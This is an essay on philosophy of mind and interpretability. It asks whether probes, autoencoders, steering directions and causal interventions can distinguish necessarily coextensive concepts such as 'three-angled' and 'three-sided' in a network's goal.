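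It is hard to say which inferences determine a concept. If they all do, a network that learns one new fact about triangles has changed its concept, and no two systems are likely to share any concept. If only some do, we need a principled line between what belongs to a concept and what merely follows from it, and Quine doubted that there was one. Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that anyone who rejects both options must accept that hardly any concepts expressed by single words are built from simpler ones.

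"Three-angled" and "three-sided" are easier to tell apart than most coextensive concepts. Someone who understands "three-angled" should be ready to conclude that a figure has angles, but needs at least a short proof to conclude that it has three sides. Knowing the proof doesn't merge the two concepts, since a geometer can move between them without effort and still say which one a given argument started from. A network with a strong connection between its corner count and its side count might be in the same position, as long as the two counts remain separate states.

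### Differences in the vehicle

Fodor put the difference in the vehicle. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, describe his view as treating a concept as a pair (R, M), where R is what the concept refers to and M, the *mode of presentation*, is whatever distinguishes it from other concepts that refer to the same thing. If triangularity and trilaterality are one property, the final states would give us (triangularity, M₁) and (triangularity, M₂).

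For Frege, M would be a sense, something abstract that different people can grasp. Fodor objected that people might grasp the same sense in different ways, just as they can think of the same planet in different ways, and we would then need something else to distinguish them. He concluded that M must be in the head. Stainton and Viger argue that a sufficiently clever follower of Frege can solve this puzzle.

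In a network, M would be some pattern of internal activity. Two copies of the angle network trained from different random starting points would probably count corners using different units, but that seems a poor reason to say that they mean "three-angled" in different senses. Fodor's view therefore needs a way of deciding when two vehicles are of the same type, which raises the further problem of how finely to distinguish computations.

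The most promising idea, which Neander mentions as one option, is that the two concepts have different parts. "Triangular" would contain a representation of angles, and "trilateral" a representation of sides. Even Dretske's definition can distinguish these parts if the examples include open zigzags, which have different numbers of angles and sides. The two concepts then differ in sense because their parts apply to different things, so there is no need for an impossible polygon with three angles but not three sides.

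But Fodor held that one representation is part of another only if it is present whenever the other is. A corner count that must be active whenever the final state is active could pass this test. If the count triggers the final state and then stops, it is only a cause of that state. A final state that can stay active on its own, for example while the triangle-maker plans its next drawing, has no parts that concern corners.

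### One content reached in two ways

On the view of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "three-angled" and "three-sided" have the same content. To believe something is to rule out some ways the world might be, so a belief's content is the set of possible cases in which it is true. Likewise, a goal's content is the set of cases that would satisfy it. A figure has three angles in exactly the cases in which it has three sides, so a system that aims to make three-angled figures has the same goal as one that aims to make three-sided figures. The two systems represent that goal in different ways, as a map and a list of directions can describe the same route.

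This view suits creatures without language, whose states have no obvious sentence-like structure. It has more trouble explaining how someone can accept that a figure is triangular but doubt that it is trilateral. Stalnaker's best-known reply is that the doubt is about words. The person knows what the figure is like but doesn't know that "trilateral" applies to figures like that. A network that has never dealt with words could not have such a doubt. If it counted three corners but four sides in a smudged drawing, we would have to describe this as a conflict between two parts of the network, not as a belief that the figure has three angles and four sides.

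Soames (2022), in *Cognitive Propositions*, explores whether there is a position in between, on which predicates that are equivalent by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" express the same property, but not all necessarily equivalent predicates do. Soames takes a *proposition*, the thing that a person believes or asserts, to be a type of mental act, such as representing a certain figure as red. The paper imagines a universe in which every object is wholly red, green or yellow. Calling something there "not red" represents it in the same way as calling it "green or yellow", so the two predicates express one property despite their different structure. The logic of "and", "or" and "not" doesn't make "three-angled" equivalent to "three-sided", so whether those two express the same property remains open.

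Soames also separates what an act represents from how the thinker brings it to mind. Suppose Soames sees his own reflection in a window, fails to recognise himself, and thinks "he is in danger". Thinking "I am in danger" would also represent Soames as being in danger, but he might believe the first and not the second. The two thoughts share a *bare* proposition, which puts no limits on how anyone brings the person to mind. Each is also an *enriched* version of that proposition, which does limit how the person is brought to mind. Soames compares a bare proposition to travelling to work, which one can only do in some particular way.

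If being triangular and being trilateral are one property, the two networks fit this pattern. Both represent the drawing as triangular, one by way of its corners and the other by way of its sides. The networks' simplicity is no obstacle, since Soames counts it as an advantage of his account that primitive agents can believe things without being able to think about propositions. But if the modal theory of properties is false and there are two properties, the networks may differ even in their bare content.

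How we should report a belief can depend on why someone wants to know. Soames describes a quiz contestant who has to name the only planet regularly seen in the evening. The contestant knows that it is either Hesperus or Phosphorus, but not that both are names for Venus. Soames is willing to say that the contestant knows that Venus is the only such planet, since either answer will win. In another setting, we might correctly say that the contestant doesn't believe it is Hesperus.

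### Logging the triangle-maker's goal

Choosing between "three-angled" and "three-sided" would become a practical problem in *thought logging*, a project Chalmers has proposed. Thought logging would take facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. His sample log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Chalmers allows that a system without a mind may have such attitudes, as a thermostat has the goal of reaching a set temperature, so a triangle-maker could have a log too.

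Chalmers draws on a format from Lewis in which an entry records an attitude, its strength, the time, and the proposition expressed by a certain sentence. The sentence is there to pick out the proposition, so the entries "Goal: the figure is triangular" and "Goal: the figure is trilateral" might record the same one. Chalmers describes propositions as structures composed of concepts on one standard view and as sets of possible cases on another, and does not insist on either.

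If propositions are sets of possible cases, the log entries "three-angled" and "three-sided" record the same goal, and a log that contained both would list it twice. If propositions are structures, the entries record different goals, and one can be correct without the other. The logger then has to find out which is correct. Chalmers expects to rely mainly on two principles, information and use, but they give the same result for both entries if the final state is only a yes or no.

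Chalmers also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record the internal mechanisms that produce each attitude. If propositions are sets of cases, the log could show that the two triangle-makers have the same goal but different mechanisms. Someone who thinks propositions are structured could instead use it as evidence about which concepts the goal contains.

A log written in English may look more precise than it is, because the logger has to choose a word such as "three-angled" or "three-sided". Lewis wanted to know a person's beliefs and desires both as that person would put them and as we would, but a triangle-maker without language has no wording of its own. Chalmers is open to new notation for contents that no sentence of ours expresses. If the goal state includes a count of corners, "triangular", taken literally as "three-angled", is the better entry. If the state is only a yes or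 no, an accurate entry would mention neither angles nor sides, and the logger may have to invent a notation for it.

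## What tests on inputs, labels and verbal descriptions can show

Most of the tools that researchers use on networks share a basic procedure. A researcher shows the network many inputs, records what happens, and compares the record with labels that mark which inputs a concept applies to. When all the inputs are closed polygons, "three-angled" and "three-sided" get exactly the same labels, so this comparison can't show which of them to write in a log entry.

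### Why the scores must be equal

For each figure x in the domain X, let a(x) be 1 if x has three angles and 0 otherwise, and let s(x) be 1 if x has three sides and 0 otherwise. Every closed polygon has as many angles as sides, so a(x) = s(x) for every x in X.

Suppose a researcher chooses figures x₁, …, xₙ from X and records the network's responses r₁, …, rₙ. A response can be anything measurable, such as a verdict, a degree of confidence or the activity of a single unit. The researcher then scores each description with some formula F:

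score for "three-angled" = F(r₁, …, rₙ, a(x₁), …, a(xₙ))

score for "three-sided" = F(r₁, …, rₙ, s(x₁), …, s(xₙ))

Each a(xᵢ) equals the matching s(xᵢ), so F has the same arguments in both lines and gives the same result. This holds whatever formula the researcher uses, however many figures there are, and whatever goes on inside the network. Choosing each figure based on earlier results doesn't help either, because the earlier responses and labels are the same under both hypotheses and so lead to the same next figure.

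In a behavioural test set, the responses are the network's verdicts, and F is the share that match the labels. A triangle-maker that gets 98 out of 100 verdicts right for "three-angled" gets the same 98 right for "three-sided".

The proof also applies to tests that look inside the network. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared how 19 earlier studies scored descriptions of neurons and other units. They found that every score is a function of two lists, one giving how active the unit is on each input and the other giving the degree to which the concept is present in each input. One example is *intersection over union*, the number of inputs on which the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. If a unit responds to all three triangles in a test set and to one of its squares, its score is 3/4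 for both "three-angled" and "three-sided".

The proof assumes that the labels are correct. Some of the studies took their labels from human raters and others from language models, and a rater who does not know the word "trilateral" may fail to apply it to a triangle. The two descriptions would then get different scores because of the rater's vocabulary, not because of the network.

### When the agreement is an accident

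If two concepts differ on some possible input, a researcher has to find such an input to see the difference. If they differ on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs include none of those inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, this chance is about 37 per cent for 1,000 inputs and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. Triangular and trilateral apply to exactly the same figures, so p is 0 and the chance is 1 however many inputs are tested.

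Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this kind in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They studied *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of a few units from a large set, in the hope that each unit will be easier to interpret. In autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they looked for units that stood for the first letter of a word. A rule describing the unit for the letter b scored 0.93 on words held back for testing but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The unit had picked up a nearby concept, roughly "the letter near the start", and also responded to strings such as "getBean", which the test on held-back words had not revealed.

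A badly chosen scoring formula can also hide a difference that is present in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to pictures of pets. If the score is the share of the unit's most activating pictures that show the concept, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. On their six pictures, three of which show wild animals, intersection over union gives "pet" a perfect score and "animal" half that. They tested 18 formulas by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five formulas passed both tests. Switching to one of those five would help a researcher distinguish pets from animals, but not angles from sides, because the labels for angles and sides are identical.

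### Probes and steering directions

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used probes to decide whether a network has a concept. They generated pictures of shapes that varied in layout, outline and stroke. A network counted as having a concept such as "horizontal" if a linear probe could learn to sort the pictures by that concept.

Training a probe means choosing weights w that make the total error as small as possible:

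total error = Σᵢ loss(w · h(xᵢ), label of xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is the network's activity on picture xᵢ. Labelling polygons by angles or by sides gives the same sum, so training from the same starting weights, with the pictures in the same order, ends at the same probe. A researcher who trained an "angle probe" and a "side probe" on polygons would have one classifier with two names.

Lovering and Pavlick also tested networks on pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature. For the triangle-maker, a useful pair would be two closed polygons with the same number of sides but different numbers of angles, and no such pair exists.

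*Steering directions* have the same limitation. A steering direction is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a network's activity to push its behaviour towards some property. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average activity on examples without the property from the average activity on examples with it. Polygons fall into the same two groups whether sorted by angles or by sides, so this method gives one direction for both concepts. A related method, testing with concept activation vectors, finds the flat boundary that best separates examples of a concept from random counterexamples, and uses the direction at right angles to it. Its users define the concept by its extension, as *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) notes, so it too gives one direction.

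Researchers can also build directions from words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a plain-language description of a personality trait and constructs contrasting cases to bring it out. Prompts about angles and prompts about sides would probably give different directions. But this would show only that the network can represent the two topics separately, not which of them its goal involves.

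### Concepts as sets of examples

*Network dissection*, an early method for interpreting image networks, finds the parts of images that most activate a neuron. It then searches a fixed vocabulary for the concept whose labelled regions overlap those parts best. Räz objects that the vocabulary may not include the right concept, in which case the method returns the closest of the wrong ones. Räz also objects that the same region of an image usually fits several descriptions. Where we see a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with Quine's argument that the evidence can leave open what a word refers to.

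Räz attributes the problem to partial extensions, since a limited set of examples doesn't determine what a concept means. More examples would help with the plane, because some shiny tubes with bars are not planes. But for triangles, even the complete set of possible examples wouldn't settle which concept is meant. Räz suggests combining several imperfect methods and trusting the concepts on which they agree. This is sensible when the methods fail for different reasons, but methods that rely on labels all fail on triangles for the same reason, so their agreement gives no further evidence.

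Zhang and colleagues go further and define a human concept as a set of data points. A unit has learned a concept to the extent that the points that activate it match that set. They chose this definition because researchers in practice use examples to infer and check their interpretations. "Triangular" and "trilateral" name the same concept under this definition, so it leaves no way to ask which one a network has. The definition makes units and concepts easy to compare, but it is even coarser than treating a concept as a set of possible cases. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would also be one concept if the data contained no creature with only one of the organs.

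Because automatic descriptions of units consist of words, they can name one of two coextensive concepts rather than the other. In a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, one language model writes a description of a unit, and another uses it to predict how active the unit will be on each piece of text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. A predictor that understood both "responds to three-angled figures" and "responds to three-sided figures" would make the same predictions from each, so both descriptions would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the method's inventors acknowledged a more general weakness. The score can't distinguish a description of what a unit does from a description of something that merely goes along with it.

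### Figures outside the domain

The proof covers only figures in X, so it doesn't apply to tests that use other figures. Open wires distinguished the two detectors in Sober's machine, and open figures could also distinguish the readings of a network. For example, a researcher could show the triangle-maker an open zigzag with three corners and four sides, and then an open chain with three sides and two corners.

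If the final state stays off for both the zigzag and the chain, the researcher has learned nothing about angles and sides. If it switches on only for the zigzag, the system's concept applies to some open figures. The two readings then apply to different things, as with the system that draws a square with a pen, so the researcher learns nothing about a difference in sense alone.

The result may not even be good evidence about the system's concept. If training used only closed polygons, it never rewarded or penalised any response to an open chain, so the response could be a by-product of how the system's parts happen to connect. Similarly, someone who has only ever handled solid coins might hesitate over a disc with a hole in it, and their answer on the spot need not reveal what they previously meant by "coin".

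The counting units are a better target, because their response to an open figure matters even if the network rejects the figure. But a probe can mislead here. For a single unbroken outline with k corners, let z be 1 if the outline is closed and 0 if it is open. Then

number of sides = k + 1 − z.

The angle network represents k, and it represents z because it checks for closure. A linear probe could therefore use both to report the number of sides perfectly, on open and closed figures, even though the network never counts sides. The probe would show that the information is available, not that the network uses it. A researcher would do better to record the counting units themselves, but would have to overwrite their activity to find out whether the final state depends on them.

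Researchers can also test the networks on damaged drawings. A triangle with ink blots over its corners is still a picture of a triangle, but the angle network may reject it while the side network accepts it. *Feature visualisation*, in which a researcher generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, might produce loose bends for a corner-counting unit and loose strokes for a side-counting one. Räz warns that such images depend partly on the choices researchers make to keep them natural-looking. Even a clear result from either test would be evidence only about the recognition route, the computation by which the network decides that a figure is a triangle, and two different routes can lead to the same content.

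### Decoding activity into words

Verbal tests need a network that handles language, so suppose the triangle-maker is a language model that writes drawing commands. The simplest test is to ask it whether its goal is to draw figures with three angles or figures with three sides. Its answer might come from what its training texts say about triangles rather than from the state that controls its drawing.

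People are not reliable on such questions either. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The experimenters could detect this only because they had a separate record of the original choice.

*Natural language autoencoders* avoid asking the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on three of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activity h at one point in the network and writes a short text z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to reproduce the activity. The verbaliser earns the reward

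−‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction, so a text earns more the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

The earlier proof does not apply to this reward, because it depends on the words and not just on which figures they apply to. Take two texts that differ only in having "three-angled" or "three-sided", and let u and w be their reconstructions. The reward for "three-angled" minus the reward for "three-sided" is

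‖h − w‖² − ‖h − u‖² = 2(h − m) · (u − w),

where m is the midpoint between u and w. This is positive when h is closer to u than to w, so the autoencoder can favour one phrase over the other.

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately reconstructing a model's internal state from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify that state, not that it describes the state correctly. They apply Frege's distinction between sense and reference to "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", which both refer to Texas. Suppose a language model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying that state as Texas. Only the first phrase tells a reader how the model reached Texas, but if a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would receive the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, since a real reconstructor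 would treat the phrases somewhat differently. Even then, the score would measure how close each reconstruction came, not which phrase gave the better explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This suggests that the texts do not work as a private code, but it also means that a small advantage for "three-angled" could be no larger than the effect of ordinary rewording.

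The verbaliser's choice of words is also weak evidence. Before the main training, it learned to produce summaries that another Claude model had written, and a penalty during training discouraged it from drifting far from that style. It may write "triangle" only because people and models usually call such figures triangles.

Checking the texts for accuracy would not help distinguish necessarily coextensive concepts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a reward for factual accuracy, using a language model to check claims about a passage against the passage. If the passage is about a triangle, "it describes a three-angled figure" and "it describes a three-sided figure" are both true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting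 false ones, but the results were noisy, and the tests covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking.

### A preference for one word

If a language model consistently preferred "triangular" to "trilateral" when describing its goal, the preference might reflect the words' usage rather than the goal's content. "Triangular" is much more common, and "trilateral" appears mostly in reports of talks between three governments, so its associations don't suit geometry.

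Word frequency strongly affects the probability a language model assigns to a sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with common or rare words in both. Sentences with rare words received much lower probabilities, but the models' accuracy at picking out the grammatical sentence was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with the most common. Comparing two sentences whose words are equally rare can therefore be informative even when the raw probabilities are not, but "triangular" and "trilateral" are not equally rare.

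Models that score answers during training show a similar bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten such models score single-word answers to questions. When the question asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words are more common in English, and after an adjustment for this, only two models still favored common words, although eight did when the question asked for the worst thing.

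Word frequency does not explain every preference. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories. More common words tended to receive more answers, but the most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 categories. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the most popular answer would have had an average share of 12 per cent, but it averaged 63 per cent. A preference for "triangular" might therefore have a cause other than frequency, but these figures are not evidence that the cause would be a difference in sense.

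Experiments on names come closer to Frege's own examples. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models the same factual questions using different names for the same person or thing. One model correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ but said that Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, was an actor. Spelling changes rarely affected whether an answer was right, but aliases and abbreviations affected it much more often.

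This resembles someone knowing a fact about the morning star but not about the evening star, though the model may simply have read more about Guetta under one name than the other. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was associated both with how often the particular name appeared in the training text and with how often the person or thing appeared under any of its names. What a model learns under one name therefore seems to carry over partly to the others. Similar errors about "trilateral" figures might show only that the word was rare in the model's training text.

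In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) set out to test Frege's idea directly. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate its own questions, then checked whether its answers to the two versions agreed. Often they did not, even for simple facts. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the error rate now matters less than the design. Ohmer and colleagues call the different versions "senses", but acknowledge that they use the word loosely, since Frege allowed two expressions to have the same sense. If a translation preserves the sense but changes the answer, it shows that the model is sensitive to wording, not to a difference in sense.

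A better experiment would use several phrases for each reading, such as "with three corners" and "three-angled" for one and "with three edges" and "three-sided" for the other, matched for frequency. A researcher could then check whether reconstructions differ more between the two groups than within them. If they did, and the triangle-maker's activity was consistently closer to the reconstructions from the phrases about angles, neither word frequency nor ordinary rewording would be a good explanation. But a model that draws a triangle by writing the coordinates of its three corners will have corners represented in its activity whatever its goal is. To attribute the result to the goal, the researcher would need to know that the activity came from the state that determines when a drawing counts as a success.

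## Tests that change a network's internal counts

To find out whether a network's verdict depends on one of its internal counts, a researcher can change the count and see whether the verdict changes. In such an *intervention*, the researcher overwrites part of the network's activity, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the output with the normal one. The new value often comes from a recording of the same network working on a different input. An intervention can therefore combine a triangle's angle count with a quadrilateral's side count, a combination that no drawing of a closed figure can have.

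### Three angles and four sides

Suppose a network keeps an angle count A and a side count S, and a separate state records whether the outline is closed. Every triangle gives A = 3 and S = 3, and every quadrilateral gives A = 4 and S = 4. A researcher shows the network a triangle and replaces A with the value from a quadrilateral, so the network now holds A = 4 and S = 3. It will reject the drawing as a triangle if it uses only the angle count, and accept it if it uses only the side count.

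Suppose the verdict on a closed figure depends only on whether A is 3 and whether S is 3. Training on closed figures fixes the verdict when both are 3 and when neither is, but the two mixed cases never come up. The verdict in each could be yes or no, so four rules fit the training. The network might accept a figure when A is 3, when S is 3, when both are 3, or when at least one is.

Two further kinds of network could confuse the results. One uses a single count for both angles and sides, so a researcher looking for two counts finds the same units twice. The other has both counts but doesn't use them to classify shapes, perhaps because it recognises triangles by their overall look. The table shows how each kind would respond.

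| Drawing | Change | Intended state | Uses angles | Uses sides | Requires both | Accepts either | One shared count | Counts unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | A becomes 4 | A = 4, S = 3 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Triangle | S becomes 4 | A = 3, S = 4 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Quadrilateral | S becomes 3 | A = 4, S = 3 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
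| Quadrilateral | A becomes 3 | A = 3, S = 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

A researcher who ran these tests only on triangles would mistake a shared count for a rule that requires both counts to be three, and unused counts for a rule that requires only one of them to be three. Testing quadrilaterals as well tells these cases apart, because the verdict always matches the value the researcher sets if the count is shared, and always matches the drawing if the counts are unused. A network with a shared count cannot register four angles and three sides at once, so its counting does not distinguish three-angled figures from three-sided ones.

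The results still need care. If the network computes S from A, changing A to 4 also changes S to 4, and a network that uses only the side count will seem to use angles. To prevent this, the researcher has to hold S at 3 while changing A. A yes or no can also hide a count's influence. Let a be 1 if A is 3 and 0 otherwise, let s be the same for S, and suppose the network accepts a closed figure when

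1.2a + 0.8s > 1.

On closed figures the sum is always 2 or 0, so the network makes no mistakes. In the mixed cases the sum is 1.2 when only A is 3 and 0.8 when only S is 3, which matches the "uses angles" column even though the side count contributes. Recording the network's confidence as well as its verdict would reveal the side count's contribution.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counted up to 49 black stones in pictures without error. When the experimenters replaced the internal representations of one to four stones with representations of empty background, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number removed. This shows that the model's count depends on its representations of the stones. But the experimenters removed the stones before the model had counted them, and did not replace a finished total. Removing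 one corner of a triangle this way would be harder, because the part of the picture that contains the corner also contains the ends of two sides.

### Finding two counts that always agree

The table assumes that the researcher knows which units hold A and which hold S. The two counts are always equal for closed figures, so recordings made on polygons can't show which units hold which count, or even that the network has two counts.

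Open figures can separate a network's count of angles from its count of sides. An open chain of four sides has three angles, as a triangle does, but as many sides as a quadrilateral. Units that respond to it as they do to a triangle may track the number of angles, and units that respond to it as they do to a quadrilateral may track the number of sides. Images of single open chains are not enough, because each chain has one more side than it has angles, so a unit that tracks one number also tracks the other. The test needs a mixture of closed figures and open chains, or drawings with different numbers of separate chains, since each chain adds one to the difference between sides and angles. *SPHINX* (2025), a generator of images for testing visual reasoning, can draw both polygons and open paths with a chosen number of vertices.

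A count can also be hard to isolate because it shows up everywhere. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) studied how vision-language models, which answer questions about images, handle diagrams of nodes joined by edges. The experimenters trained probes to find where a model's activity carried information such as the colour of a node, then replaced the activity there with an average. Doing this for node colour, node shape and edge colour made all four models less accurate. But in one model, the number of edges was readable at every position in most layers, so the intervention and its control replaced the same activity. Comparing them couldn't show whether the model used the edge count, and the experimenters had to design a more selective intervention. The side count in a triangle-maker might be just as widespread, since anything that carries the angle count and the closure signal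 also carries the number of sides.

The researcher can avoid the problem by overwriting the closure state and leaving the counts alone. The researcher shows the network an open chain with four sides and three bends, and sets its closure state to "closed". The network then holds A = 3 and S = 4 for a figure that it registers as closed, and the researcher doesn't have to work out which units hold which count. A network that uses angles accepts the chain, and one that uses sides rejects it. A second chain, with three sides and two bends, separates the remaining rules, because a network that accepts either count accepts both chains and a network that requires both counts rejects both. This is like putting an open wire straight into the angle detector in Sober's machine, bypassing the closure detector.

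The method works only if the network represents closure separately from its counts of angles and sides. In a single unbroken outline, the two counts are equal exactly when the outline is closed, so a network with both counts could check closure by comparing them. It would then reject A = 3 and S = 4 as an ordinary open chain, but in the table it would look like a network that requires both counts.

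### If a triangle had four sides

One might sum up a "yes" for A = 3 and S = 4 by saying that the network would accept a triangle that had four sides. This is a *counterpossible*, a conditional about something that could not happen. The standard account, which Timothy Williamson defends, makes it trivially true, as it did the claims about feeding an impossible figure to Sober's machine. Daniel Nolan, who used the Hobbes example against this account, gives another in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Platonic solids can have at most 20 faces, but if a piece of steel were a Platonic solid with 36 faces, it would have more faces than any steel dodecahedron. That seems true, while the claim that it would have fewer seems false. Nolan argues that the difference lies in the pieces of steel and not only in how we represent them.

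The researcher need not take sides in this dispute. "If A were 3 and S were 4, this network would accept the drawing" is an ordinary conditional, because the researcher can make its first half true by changing two numbers in a computer. Networks that use angles and networks that use sides would therefore behave differently in possible situations, and someone who agrees with Williamson can accept every entry in the table.

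Drawing a conclusion about triangles from the altered counts requires a further assumption that if a triangle had four sides, the network would register three angles and four sides and otherwise work as usual. This assumption is itself a counterpossible, so the experiment can't show Williamson's followers that some counterpossibles are false. Nolan's followers could defend it by pointing to how the counter works, but they would first have to say which impossible case they mean. Someone who tries to imagine a triangle with four sides may well picture a quadrilateral, which also has four angles, and both networks would reject that. The intervention avoids this ambiguity by holding the angle count at 3.

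The network never enters such a state in normal use, so its response may show nothing about how it normally works. This concern has some force against the rules that require both counts or accept either. In the weighted example, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 turns a network that matches the "uses angles" column into one that requires both counts, and training on closed figures doesn't favor either threshold. The concern has much less force when the verdict doesn't respond to S at all, because then S has no influence on the verdict for an ordinary triangle either, and the intervention only reveals this.

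### Sorting a list or looking for repeats

Researchers can also compare a network's activity with that of other networks whose procedure they already know. Sun and Toneva did this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), using a task with its own pair of necessarily coextensive concepts. A network receives ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and has to decide whether they are a *permutation*, meaning that every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once. It could sort the list and check that it reads 1 to 10, or it could look for repeats.

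These tests must agree. If the sorted list is 1 to 10, nothing repeats. Conversely, if nothing repeats, the ten places hold ten different numbers, and since only ten numbers are available, each appears once and the sorted list is 1 to 10. As with triangles, the proof depends on the domain. If the list could contain 11, the numbers from 2 to 11 would have no repeats but would not sort to 1 to 10.

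Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for the task. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which guarantees that each number is larger than the one before. The other two procedures look for repeats. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller entries in the list and checks whether any two counts match. Equal numbers have equal counts, and the larger of two different numbers has a larger count, so two counts match only when the list contains a repeat.

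The agreement is not quite perfect. One sorting procedure checks that the differences between neighbouring numbers are all equal. As the paper describes it, this procedure would also accept ten identical numbers, since every difference would be 0.

Sun and Toneva turned each procedure into a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 100 variants of each, with two to six layers and very different widths. They trained each variant to respond to interventions as the original did, so that it would keep the same procedure. All 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate.

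To compare two procedures, Sun and Toneva took a network that used each and added a fresh variant of one of them. They checked whether the variant's activity was closer to that of the network with its own procedure than the other network's activity was, where "closer" means that a linear formula converts one into the other with less error. If p is the proportion of such comparisons in which the variant was closer, averaged over both directions, the similarity score is

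1 − |2p − 1|.

The score is 1 if the activity gives no clue to the procedure (p = 1/2) and 0 if the variant is always closer (p = 1).

The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between them and the other two. A score of 0.43 corresponds to a p of about 0.79, and 0.01 to a p of about 0.995. The 0.43 average seems to include each procedure's comparison with itself. If those four scores were close to 1, the average between different sorting procedures was about 0.24, still far above 0.01.

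The networks' activity almost always showed whether they sorted the list or looked for repeats, even though the two tests accept the same lists. But the networks made some errors, and two networks that are each 96 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 8 per cent of lists, so they only approximate two systems that always agree.

The method also worked on language models not built to follow a known procedure. The models had to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families do this with different internal mechanisms. Sun and Toneva's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

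A researcher could build 100 networks that count corners and 100 that count sides, then see which group the triangle-maker resembles. I expect a less clear result than for lists, because counting corners and counting sides are much alike, while sorting and looking for repeats are very different computations. The triangle-maker might also resemble neither group. As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, their method can show that two networks work the same way without showing how they work.

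### The clock and the pizza

Whether two networks work in the same way depends on how finely one describes them. Researchers have disagreed about the answer even for networks small enough to examine completely. These networks did *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours and reported finding two algorithms.

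Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. Its score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. This point is closer to the centre the farther apart a and b lie on the circle, and the score becomes

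|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so both algorithms give their highest score to the correct answer. The only exception would be two exactly opposite inputs, where the factor is 0, but that can't happen with 59 hours. When the inputs are nearly opposite, though, the pizza algorithm scores the correct answer only slightly above the others. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

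The researchers used this difference in confidence to tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend mainly on the difference a − b. They measured how much that score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Triangles with ink blots over their corners could give similar evidence about a triangle-maker with graded verdicts.

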